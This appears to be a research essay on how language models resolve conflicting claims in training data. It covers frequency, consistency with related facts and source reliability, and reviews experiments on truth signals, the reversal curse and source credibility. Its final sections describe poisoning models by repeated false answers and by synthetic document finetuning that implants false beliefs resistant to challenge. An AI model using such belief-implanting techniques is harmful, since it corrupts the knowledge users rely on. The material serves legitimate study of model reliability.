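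This helps anyone who asks the model a question, but it is mass splitting and doesn't show that the model favours the truth. The correct answer's total probability still equals its share of the corpus. The advantage also disappears if the errors follow one false rule, because the false answer to a new problem then also has a probability of 0.5.

### True statements beside other true statements

When a language model processes a statement, its internal activity differs depending on whether the statement is true. A linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of that activity, can often detect the difference across many subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training produces this signal because of co-occurrence, meaning which statements tend to appear together. A writer who says that the moon landing was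 a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so recognizing the first statement as false helps a model predict the second.

A test of this idea used artificial sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes. A sequence might pair France with Paris and then Churchill with British. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and otherwise drawn at random. Since a sequence is either true or false as a whole, a model can use the first pair to judge whether the last token will be the correct attribute.

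A model that ignores this clue should give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that uses it can be almost certain after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving on the last token is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are. Unlike the preference in the compression argument, this saving follows directly from the training loss, so the loss does reward a network for tracking truth in a corpus that mixes true and false sequences.

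Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a network with a single layer could do this. At the second subject, the network combines signals from the tokens before it. The first subject contributes a positive signal for its memorized attribute, and the attribute that appeared contributes a negative signal for itself. These signals cancel if the pair is true, because the two attributes match, but both remain if the pair is false. Layer normalization then rescales the combined signals to a fixed overall size. After a true pair, little remains besides the signal for the next attribute, so rescaling strengthens it and the network predicts that attribute confidently. The prediction is less certain after a false pair because the leftover signals take up part of the fixed size.

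In their main experiment, the researchers trained such a network on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true. It memorized the attributes within 1,000 batches, but it still predicted the memorized attribute with near-certainty even after a false pair. A linear classifier could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false pairs. This separation appeared later when false sequences were rarer, and it never appeared when a fully trainable network saw only true sequences. Small networks trained on English sentences, such as statements about what language a person speaks, went through the same stages.

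The evidence from large models is less specific. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false statements before a sentence, Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, gave the correct ending a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. The co-occurrence argument predicts this, but a model that only copied the pattern of its prompt might do the same. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, factual recall and the truth signal grew together during most of training, without the clear separation into stages. The researchers found no sign that layer normalization produced the signal in that model, and they present their mechanism as one possible cause.

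It is also uncertain how strongly false statements cluster in real text. In a collection of 2,913 articles, annotators labelled 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label records whether an event happened according to the text, so an accurate report that a meeting never took place counts as false. The result is therefore only weak evidence that inaccurate claims occur together.

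In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, and the network has no other way to identify it. The network first memorizes the most frequent answers, then uses them to classify the statements around them. Co-occurrence makes a truth signal useful to the network, but frequency still determines what the signal marks as true.

### Facts that follow a pattern and exceptions

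In an older paper, *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) compared fit and repetition more directly. They trained versions of the masked model BERT from scratch on invented facts, deliberately making the models too small to memorize everything. Many of the facts followed a pattern shared by a group, such as many primates eating fruit. Others were exceptions, such as one primate that eats tubers.

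When each fact appeared once, the network recalled all the facts that followed a pattern but only about 80% of the exceptions. With ten copies of each exception, it recalled all the exceptions, but its recall of the pattern-following facts fell to about 90%. So fitting a pattern improved recall of a fact much as extra repetition did, and enough repetition more than made up for a poor fit. When capacity was scarce, storing more of one kind of fact left less room for the other.

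This fits what the compression argument implies about storage. Once a network has stored the pattern, it needs little more to recall each fact that follows it, but it has to store each exception separately. However, the exceptions didn't contradict the other facts, since a primate that eats tubers can also eat fruit. The experiment therefore shows that facts are easier to memorize when other facts support them, but not that such a fact would displace a rival version.

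### The inferences that models fail to draw

The main objection to the consistency account is that language models often fail to connect facts they learned separately. The ferry's closure can affect a model's belief about the bridge's date only if what the model learns from one document changes its predictions about a different claim. There is good evidence that this can fail to happen even when the connection is trivial.

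The standard example is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* by finetuning models on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Thirty of these facts put the description before the name, each in 30 different wordings. The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of them when given the description, but was right 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. Models trained on the name first failed in the same way when asked for the name from the description.

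The probabilities are stronger evidence against the consistency account than the wrong answers are. A related fact could matter by slightly raising the probability of the correct answer, even if the model's top answer stayed the same. But for facts learned with the name first, Berglund and colleagues found that when they gave the model the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger datasets and different model families didn't help. They also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name in only 33%. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal personal information.

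The inference about the bridge is harder than a reversal because it combines two facts, that the ferry closed in 1931 and that the bridge replaced it. Kassner and colleagues tested inferences of this form. Their training text stated, for example, that leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, and the model had to infer that leopards are faster than snails. The model recalled nearly all the facts in its training text but got only 0.01% of the held-out conclusions right.

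One reply is that the reversal curse comes from a particular way of training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversals. But this training also gives the model the fact in the other order, so it doesn't show that the model can infer a reversal on its own. Golovneva and colleagues also argue that a larger corpus won't solve the problem, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely.

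A better reply is that models can pick up a pattern from many documents even if they miss the implications of one. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five tasks in which researchers finetuned models on text that implied a fact without stating it. The models could then state the fact and use it in new tasks without reasoning step by step, and GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies this as inductive reasoning, in which a model infers what scattered observations have in common. Results from Kassner and colleagues also support this reply. When they put entities into groups of ten whose members shared the same relations, accuracy on two-step conclusions rose from almost zero to a peak of 76%.

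Models also do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used classifiers to read truth signals from the activity of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The signal for a claim generally changed when a supporting or contradicting sentence came before it. Changing the signal for the earlier sentence also affected the signal for the claim, so the signals seem to play a part in the inference. But unrelated sentences often changed them too. These findings matter for training because a single document can mention both the ferry and the opening date, and the network then processes them together. It is less clear whether such an inference has a lasting effect on the weights.

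The objection is strong if the account claims that one related fact can overturn a repeated claim. It is much weaker if many related facts point to the same version, because the models in these experiments did draw inferences in that case. The two facts about the ferry and the designer are probably too few.

### Related facts and the date of the bridge

The compression argument can still give a rough idea of how much related facts should help when a network does use them. Suppose the network has learned that half of all bridges open in the year their ferry closes, and that the rest are equally likely to open in any of 63 other years. Given that the ferry closed in 1931, encoding the bridge's opening date takes 1 bit if the date is 1931 and about 7 bits if it is 1941.

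But 70 documents in the corpus give 1941. If the network relied on the ferry alone, encoding those documents would take about 490 bits, and encoding the 30 documents that give 1931 would take another 30 bits. If it also stored 1941 as a second answer, which would take about 7 bits, and matched the frequencies, encoding all 100 documents would take about 88 bits. Storing those 7 bits would therefore save more than 400. If only one document gave 1941, storing the date would save about as many bits as it used. Compression is therefore a reason to ignore a poorly fitting version that appears once, but not one that appears 70 times.

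The training updates lead to a similar conclusion. Related facts could give 1931 a high probability before the network is trained on any document that dates the opening. But as the earlier formula showed, those documents on average push the probability of 1941 towards 0.7, wherever it starts. Direct statements would then gradually remove 1931's early advantage, unless further training on the related facts keeps restoring it.

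1931 takes fewer bits because it fits the related facts, not because it is true. If enough related claims fit the guidebook's false story, 1941 would take fewer bits instead.

Co-occurrence may even favour the wrong date. If the network treats the most frequent answer as true, it will rate pages that give 1931 as less trustworthy than pages that give 1941. Co-occurrence would help 1931 only if the pages that give it were accurate about other, well-documented subjects and the pages that give 1941 contained other mistakes. The advantage would then come from the sources' record of accuracy, which is the basis of the third account.

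### Predictions that separate fit from frequency

Some of the consistency account's predictions differ from those of simple frequency matching:

1. More documents about the ferry should raise the probability of 1931 above the frequency-matching value of 0.3, even if none of them dates the bridge's opening.
2. If no document dates the opening at all, the related facts should still make 1931 more probable than other years.
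3. Related facts should matter most when direct statements are rare. With seven documents for 1941 and three for 1931, the result should be further from 0.7 and 0.3 than with 700 and 300.
4. If correct answers and errors are equally frequent, the correct answers should receive more than half of the total probability, counting every possible error, when the errors are random, and about half when they are systematic.
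5. Random errors should lose less probability to the correct answer if a visible feature of the question begins to predict which error will appear, even if the number of errors stays the same.

The fourth and fifth predictions depend on the step of the compression argument that fails for an ideal learner. If experiments confirmed them, the cause would have to lie in how real networks train. The first three predictions require only that related facts influence a network's answers, so they could hold even if the compression argument is wrong.

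## The case that the version from the more reliable kind of text wins

For related facts to favour 1931, a network has to connect the ferry and the designer to the bridge, and networks often fail to make such connections. The third account doesn't require them. According to this account, a network learns during training which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of the corpus, then gives more weight to new claims in those kinds of text. If county registers usually agree with other documents and guidebooks often don't, a network could favour the register's date for the bridge without using the facts about the ferry or the designer.

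A kind of text is any set of texts that a network can recognize from the words, such as by a named source, a formal style or frequent spelling mistakes. Its *record* is how well its claims on other questions agree with the rest of the corpus.

### What a good record is worth

Probability theory gives a yardstick for how much a record should matter. Suppose that registers are right about 90% of dates and guidebooks about 60%, that their errors are independent, and that 1931 and 1941 are the only possible years and equally likely at the outset. If one register gives 1931 and one guidebook gives 1941, the probability of 1931 is

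(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

A register multiplies the odds of its date by 9, and each guidebook multiplies the odds of its own date by 1.5. One register therefore outweighs five guidebooks, which together multiply the odds by about 7.6, but not six, which multiply them by about 11.4. Guidebooks that copy from each other should count for less.

Next-token training does not require a network to do this calculation. A sentence that names the register is a different prompt from one that names the guidebook, so a network can predict the year in both by memorizing which year each source gives. If every document names its source, the loss can reach its minimum without determining how the network completes "The bridge opened in", which names no source. That completion depends on how the network generalizes, so only experiments can show whether a source's record affects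 it.

### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models favour claims in some styles over others. They invented 1,000 people and, for each comparison, wrote two versions of every person's life that differed in birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For example, one version might appear only in newspaper style and the other only in the style of a novel, with openings such as "Once upon a time". Each version appeared in five biographies with different wording, so the two had the same claim frequency.

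The researchers finetuned LLaMA2-7B on these biographies. They then compared the probabilities it gave to two short, plain statements, each giving one version of a fact such as the person's birthday. Their *preference score* is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the first style's version the higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Comparison | All attributes | Birth date | Employer |
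|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

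The model preferred formal styles to informal ones, and showed almost no preference between two formal or two informal styles. But the preference was modest. The newspaper's version scored 63.9% against the novel's, so the novel's version was still more probable in over a third of the pairs. The score also counts only which version was more probable, so the newspaper's version could have led narrowly in many pairs. Birth dates account for much of the effect. Without them, the newspaper's average falls to 59.9% against novels and 56.5% against social media, and the average for good spelling falls to 55.7%.

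The plain test statements might have favoured newspapers by resembling newspaper prose. To check this, Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel, and the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the comparisons with novels. The scores for single attributes were much less stable. With the new wording, the score fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for majors. The average is therefore better evidence than the score for any single attribute.

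Other models showed the same preferences to different degrees. Pythia-6.9B preferred the newspaper version to the social media version in 77.3% of pairs, but the well-spelled version to the poorly spelled one in only 53.3%. Two Chinese models, trained and tested on Chinese translations, preferred the newspaper version in 57.2% and 60.1% of pairs. Among the Pythia models, larger ones preferred newspapers more strongly. Another test used ten styles of text, each with a different version of the same people's lives, and the more formal styles, including textbooks and Wikipedia articles, again did best.

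These comparisons do not show why models prefer formal text. Li and colleagues also finetuned the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting versions, and it learned facts faster from newspapers and scientific reports. Formal sentences may just be easier to learn from, perhaps because they state facts more directly or because the model has already trained on more text like them. Either would produce a preference for newspapers even if newspapers were no more accurate than novels.

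### Giving an invented source a record

To test the effect of a source's record directly, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspaper names, A and B, that had no record. They started each biography with "According to" and one of the names, then divided the invented people into an evidence group and a test group.

Each person in the evidence group had a biography from A and a biography from B that gave conflicting facts. Other biographies, with no named source, supported one version or the other. The ratio of support for A's version to support for B's ranged from 5:5 in the balanced condition to 9:1 in the most unequal one. Each person in the test group had only two biographies, one from A and one from B, and they disagreed.

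Claim frequency was therefore tied for everyone in the test group, with one biography for each version and no other biography supporting either version. The only relevant difference was how well A and B had agreed with the biographies of other people, so neither a simple count nor fit with related facts could produce a consistent preference for A.

With balanced support, the preference score for the test group was close to 50%. It rose for all five attributes as the support for A on the evidence group increased. At 9:1, the preference developed gradually and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data. The result also held when both groups of biographies cited the same invented newspaper, *Global News*, with volume numbers below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B, so that the model had to use a numerical pattern to tell the sources apart.

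In every unequal condition, A was on the majority side for every person in the evidence group, so the ratio changed only the size of the majority. A learner that recorded only whether A had sided with the majority would have treated 6:4 and 9:1 alike, but the model's preference grew with the ratio. The preference apparently depends on how much of the surrounding text agrees with a source.

The position of the source's name also affected the model's internal activity. When the name came first, activity for biographies from the same group became more similar, and groups A and B separated. The groups did not separate when the name came last. These models process text left to right, so a name at the end of a document cannot influence the prediction of a claim before it. A source named in a headline may therefore have more effect than the same source named in a footnote.

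The researchers then used the same method on the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the two styles had equal support on other people, and it reversed when support favoured novels by 9:1. A style's record can therefore override a preference acquired in pretraining. This makes it plausible that newspapers' record in the pretraining text produced the original preference, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this with a pretraining experiment.

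### Records based on related facts

The supporting biographies in that experiment restated a source's claims. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) instead gave sources a track record based on related facts.

Researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, or aliases. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" linked the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the tag "qwerty" stood in for a source. Other documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. These answers were related facts, because none of them restated a definition. Definitions with one tag were always consistent with the answers, while definitions with a second tag never were.

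The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers finetuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions with both tags, along with the questions and answers.
2. They continued finetuning on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions or answers. They then asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered more accurately about new aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but was consistent across 20 runs, each with new random strings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage changed how much the model learned from text in the second. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the difference, and the model's loss on the two kinds of definition was almost identical.

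The researchers also varied how reliably the tags indicated whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tags were uninformative, the model treated both sources alike, and whether it adopted a definition depended only on the definition's fit with the answers. The model's preference for the reliable source grew as the tags became more informative. When the tags were right for 95% of aliases, the model was more likely to adopt a definition that contradicted the answers but came from the reliable source than one that fitted the answers but came from the unreliable source.

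This is the closest comparison so far of the second and third accounts, and the source's record had more influence than fit with the related facts. The result is narrow because the researchers measured adoption by asking for the name behind an alias, which is close to asking the model to repeat the definition. The related facts might have had more influence on questions that required further inference.

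An unexpected result complicates the idea that the model learned to favour the reliable source. In the second stage, some definitions had a new third tag, and the model was better at naming the people in these definitions than in those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to learn less from the unreliable source.

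### How a record could change what a model learns

One proposed mechanism involves gradients. The gradient for a piece of text shows how the loss on that text responds to a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step of size η on the definition lowers the loss on the question by about

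η (g_d · g_q).

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. When the gradients are at right angles, the model can learn the definition without improving its answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, before the model had trained on the new aliases, gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with the gradients for the corresponding questions. The first stage had therefore changed how far learning from a definition would generalise. This may be a side effect of training on small batches, which tends to favour weights for which different batches have similar gradients. Larger batches weakened the effect, but they also made the model worse at everything else, so the cause remains uncertain.

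A test with linear classifiers gave evidence against another possibility, that the model stores the source along with the claim and takes it into account when answering. With the standard order of tag, alias and name, a classifier could not identify from the model's activity during a question which tag had introduced the alias. If a source's record matters only when the model learns a claim, later evidence that the source is unreliable would not necessarily weaken what the model has already learned from it.

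*Out-of-Context Abduction* offers a more demanding interpretation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why its claims fit other training text. It applies this interpretation to Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results and to those of *Taken out of context* (2023). In the 2023 study, two sources made conflicting claims about what various chatbots do, and demonstrations for some of the chatbots matched the more reliable source. The researchers then tested the model on chatbots without demonstrations. *Out-of-Context Abduction* reports that models in both studies learned more from the reliable sources, but either an inference about reliability or a change in gradient alignment could produce this result.

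### Sources with a common style

Most sources in a real corpus are too small to have much of a track record. A local history, for example, may make only a few claims that appear anywhere else. A network would therefore have to group sources and apply the group's track record to each of them. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks do this. In the paper, a *persona* is a group of sources that share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. Under its hypothesis, a model infers which persona would have written a prompt, then continues as that persona would.

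One test of this idea used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A linear classifier could partly predict whether the model's answer would be true from its activity while it processed the question, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%. The wording of a question thus seems to affect whether the model's answer is true.

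Finetuning Alpaca on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement, so practice in answering questions does not explain the gain. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model switched to a truthful persona it had learned in pretraining. But they note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could score higher by answering "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share that human raters judged truthful rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

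The researchers could not control Alpaca's pretraining text, so they also trained small networks from scratch on artificial arithmetic. Each operator symbol had a true and a false meaning. For example, if these were addition and subtraction, applying the symbol to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1, respectively. Every equation began with the name of the agent that produced it, and this name served as the source.

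In one corpus, agents A and B nearly always used the true meaning of all four symbols, and agent C nearly always used the false ones. Four other agents, some more truthful than others, appeared with only three of the symbols. When later given equations that combined these four agents with the fourth symbol, the network favoured the true result for the most truthful agent and the false result for the least truthful one. Two of the three agents that had used the fourth symbol in training used it truthfully, so the overall count favoured the true result in both cases, but the agent's record determined which result the network preferred.

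This worked only because the agents' truthfulness was similar across symbols. In a second corpus, A, B and C were each truthful about two of the four symbols, with little overlap. The network then gave false results for the most truthful of the other agents, because the training agent most similar to it was wrong about the fourth symbol. Similarly, a register's accuracy about property boundaries would be little reason to trust its date for the bridge if such sources were often wrong about dates.

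These experiments show that a network can reproduce what a particular kind of source would say, which is different from favouring that source when the prompt doesn't indicate one. In the arithmetic experiment, the prompt always named the agent. Classifiers could recover both the true and the false result from the network's activity, whichever agent was named. The network had learned both versions, and the prompt affected which one it produced.

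Later work by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that a shared style isn't essential. Their network learned to separate true from false sequences even though the two did not differ in style.

### Earlier statements in the same document

A network can also learn how reliably a document's opening statements predict the rest of it. When a document repeats a fact, the network can predict the second mention by copying the first or by recalling the fact from its weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied which of these two methods a network learns to use during training. The experiments started with untrained networks, so they also show how a network can come to rely on one kind of text before any finetuning.

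The researchers trained an 8-layer network on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. They then gave the network a document with false details about one of these people and checked whether it repeated those details or gave the ones it had learned in training.

When the two paragraphs in the training documents always agreed, the network nearly always followed the document, even though it gave its remembered answers a probability of 0.998 without one. The researchers then changed 1% of the details in the first paragraph about each person and left the second paragraph correct. The network again followed the document early in training, but gradually switched to its remembered answers. Its confidence in those answers was 0.997, almost the same as before, so greater confidence cannot explain the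 switch.

Kim and colleagues attribute the switch to the limited accuracy of copying. If 1% of opening statements are wrong, a network that copies them will predict the second mention correctly at most 99% of the time, so recall becomes the better strategy once it is more than 99% accurate. A low error rate in the opening statements therefore has a large effect when recall is almost perfect, but should have little effect when recall is poor.

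In another version of the corpus, a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in natural text. As expected, the network came to give the answers stored in its weights for the most frequent 5% of people, but kept following the document for the rarest 5%, sometimes even when it could have recalled the correct answer. The uneven distribution also preserved the network's ability to use documents about unfamiliar people. With 1% of opening details wrong, its accuracy on that task was 84.0%, compared with 31.5% when everyone appeared equally often. When the documents contained no errors, uneven frequencies had no comparable effect on which source the network followed.

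Checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo showed a similar development on questions about the capitals of countries. The models at first followed false statements in the prompt and later favoured the capitals they had learned. By the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the learned capital in 87% of cases and the false one in 5%. After instruction tuning, these figures were 18% and 78%. Instruction tuning may therefore greatly change how readily a model accepts what a document states.

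These results support the idea that a network's reliance on a kind of text depends on how accurate that kind of text has been. They do not directly show which of two conflicting versions a network stores in its weights, because the prompt competed with a fact that the network had already learned, and the correct version was also far more frequent than any error in the artificial corpus.

### Evidence from full-scale pretraining

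Much of the evidence that a source's track record affects which version a model learns comes from finetuning. A pretraining corpus is much larger, its sources are less clearly marked, and the evidence about each source is scattered among unrelated documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found their effect in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, but it was weak.

Some researchers have pretrained larger models with information about the source added to each document. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that received each document's web address needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark performance that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. This advantage may not last, because *Beyond URLs* (2025) found the same speed-up from detailed scores of document quality, but ordinary training caught up as training continued.

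One explanation is that the model learns which sources are useful and gives their documents more weight. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests both this and an alternative, that source labels only help the model organize its training text and carry no information about quality. Its results fit the alternative better, since topic labels worked about as well as source labels. But topic labels had no such benefit in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, so the evidence is mixed. These studies measured general performance, and a model could learn faster from labelled text without favouring the more reliable source's version of a disputed fact.

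### Records, repetition and majorities

Even in finetuning, a source's track record has a small effect on what a model learns compared with what probability theory would justify. In the main experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, one source was always right and the other always wrong, so an ideal learner would have accepted every new claim from the first and none from the second. The model learned from both, and only slightly more from the reliable one.

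It is also unclear how much repetition a source's good record can outweigh. Li and colleagues kept claim frequency equal when they tested the effect of a record, so their scores don't show whether one register would outweigh two guidebooks or twenty. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it concerns documents in a prompt. It found that models preferred some types of source when documents conflicted, but that repeating the claims of less credible sources could reverse the preference. If training works the same way, a source's record will matter most when the competing claims appear about equally often.

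A more basic objection is that a source's good record can itself come from repetition. In Li and colleagues' experiment, source A earned a good record because more biographies repeated its version of other people's lives. The third account then resembles the frequency account applied to other questions. It still makes a different prediction about any single question, because a source that usually agrees with the majority can make a minority version more believable. But a record earned this way doesn't protect against widespread errors. If hundreds of websites repeat the same set of conspiracy theories, each agrees with a large part of the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misconceptions could make an unreliable source appear reliable in this way. Similarly, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models respond to outside claims, they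 are more sensitive to a source's popularity than to its reliability.

A source can also build a record of reliability when its claims fit related facts, as the experiment with aliases showed. But the training text in that experiment contained five answers about each alias and only one definition, so most of the relevant text also supported the reliable source. A better test would compare two sources, one whose claims are often repeated in other documents but conflict with related facts, and one whose claims are rarely repeated but fit related facts.

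On the third account, then, the date favoured for the bridge depends on how well each source's other claims match the rest of the corpus. The register's record should help 1931 if its entries on other local events match and the guidebook's do not. But if dozens of travel sites have also copied the guidebook's other claims, the guidebook may have the better record, which would help its mistaken date.

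## When a repeated claim contradicts what the model already knows

Most of the experiments so far used invented people and places, so the models had no earlier answers to replace. But developers often continue training a finished model on new text, some of which contradicts what the model learned before. An old answer can be hard to replace because the earlier corpus repeated it many times, as the frequency account predicts, or because many related facts fit it and conflict with the new claim, as the consistency account predicts. These two causes are easy to confuse because either can make the model give the new claim a very low probability at the start of the new training.

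### How much a low starting probability should slow the change

The training updates described earlier give a rough forecast. Suppose that a finished model gives 1931 a probability of 0.99 as the bridge's opening date and 1941 a probability of 0.01, and that its developers continue training on documents that all give 1941. As before, each document raises the score difference d in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability of 1941. If a document can raise d by at most η, and D is the initial gap between the two scores, the two dates become equally likely after about

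(D + 1 − e^(−D)) / η

documents. For a starting probability of 0.01, D is 4.6, so with η = 0.1 the change takes about 56 documents. For a starting probability of 0.0001, D is 9.2 and the change takes about 102. Making the new date a hundred times less likely at the start doesn't even double the number of documents needed.

In next-token training, earlier documents matter only through their effect on the weights. Past repetition should therefore give an old answer some protection, but far less than it would if the model kept a count of documents. With such a count, a model that had seen 10,000 documents for 1931 would need another 10,000 for 1941 before it rated the two dates equally.

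This forecast leaves out related facts and assumes that none of the new documents gives 1931. If some do, frequency matching makes 1941 the top answer only when more than half of the new documents give that year.

### Repeating false answers to easy questions

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tried to overwrite facts that most models know. They took 52 questions and paired each correct answer with a plausible false one. For example, the fastest animal was either the cheetah or the tiger, and the First World War ended in either 1918 or 1922. Each answer appeared in many short texts, in styles from encyclopaedia entries to forum posts. The researchers continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone, and varied the share that gave the false answer.

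| Texts with the false answer | Replies with the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports 55% for exposure between 50% and 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only at 90% and 100%. The peak came from the largest model, so greater size did not protect against the false claims. At every exposure level, roughly 25% to 35% of replies matched neither answer. The false texts mostly replaced correct replies with false ones, rather than with replies that matched neither.

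These results are fairly close to frequency matching. If about 30% of replies were ambiguous at every exposure level, false answers made up about 10% of the clear replies at 10% exposure, a little over 40% at 50%, and 80% to 90% at the highest levels. So the old answers kept at most a small advantage. The comparison is rough because the figures pool many questions and prompt formats, and because a share of replies differs from the probability of one answer.

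The models' preferences also shifted abruptly towards the false answers after staying stable over many checkpoints. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four texts per step, that is about 77 texts per question, assuming an even spread. The paper equates 1,000 steps with about 100,000 tokens, but its settings allow up to 1,024 tokens per step, so the true figure could be nearer a million. Either amount is tiny compared with the pretraining data, in which the capital of France presumably appeared many thousands of times.

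Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical level. A simpler possibility is that the score difference between two answers could change steadily, and the preferred answer would switch abruptly when the difference crossed zero. The curves show how often the wrong answer scored higher over time. They fit either explanation, although steady change would produce them only if many questions crossed zero at about the same time.

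Other tests suggest that the models did more than memorize a phrase, but that their other knowledge didn't consistently change to fit the new answers. When asked to justify a false answer, early checkpoints gave coherent explanations. One justified an atomic number of 4 for helium by claiming that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations became repetitive and fragmented. The models also answered fewer questions correctly in Russian as training went on. Their Russian replies became ambiguous more often than their English ones, which converged on the false answer.

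Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, much further than after similar training without false answers. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved at formal logic for no obvious reason, so the benchmark results warrant some caution. The training text was also unusual because it contained only these 52 questions. An ordinary update would mix in other material, which reduced the loss of old knowledge in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues.

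### False claims with a supporting story

Churina and colleagues changed individual answers without building a world in which those answers made sense. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues, who implanted the false baking temperature, described a world where the claim was true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. Another language model then generated 40,000 documents to fit each description, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers finetuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning.

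They measured success by *belief depth*, or how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. The tests of inference, challenge and internal activity described earlier each measure one part of it. The claims fell into four groups.

| Type of claim | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
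| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The method worked well for most claims outside the egregious group. The finetuned models used these claims in practical tasks and in rough numerical estimates several steps removed from the claim. The models mostly stuck to the claims when told that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also stuck to the claims through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. They gave up claims in the egregious group more easily, especially when asked to find the errors in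 a text that contained the claim.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers. Increasing its reasoning to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to its answers. In one case, its reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake a cake at 350 °F, so it could evidently still recall the old version, but it still chose 450 °F.

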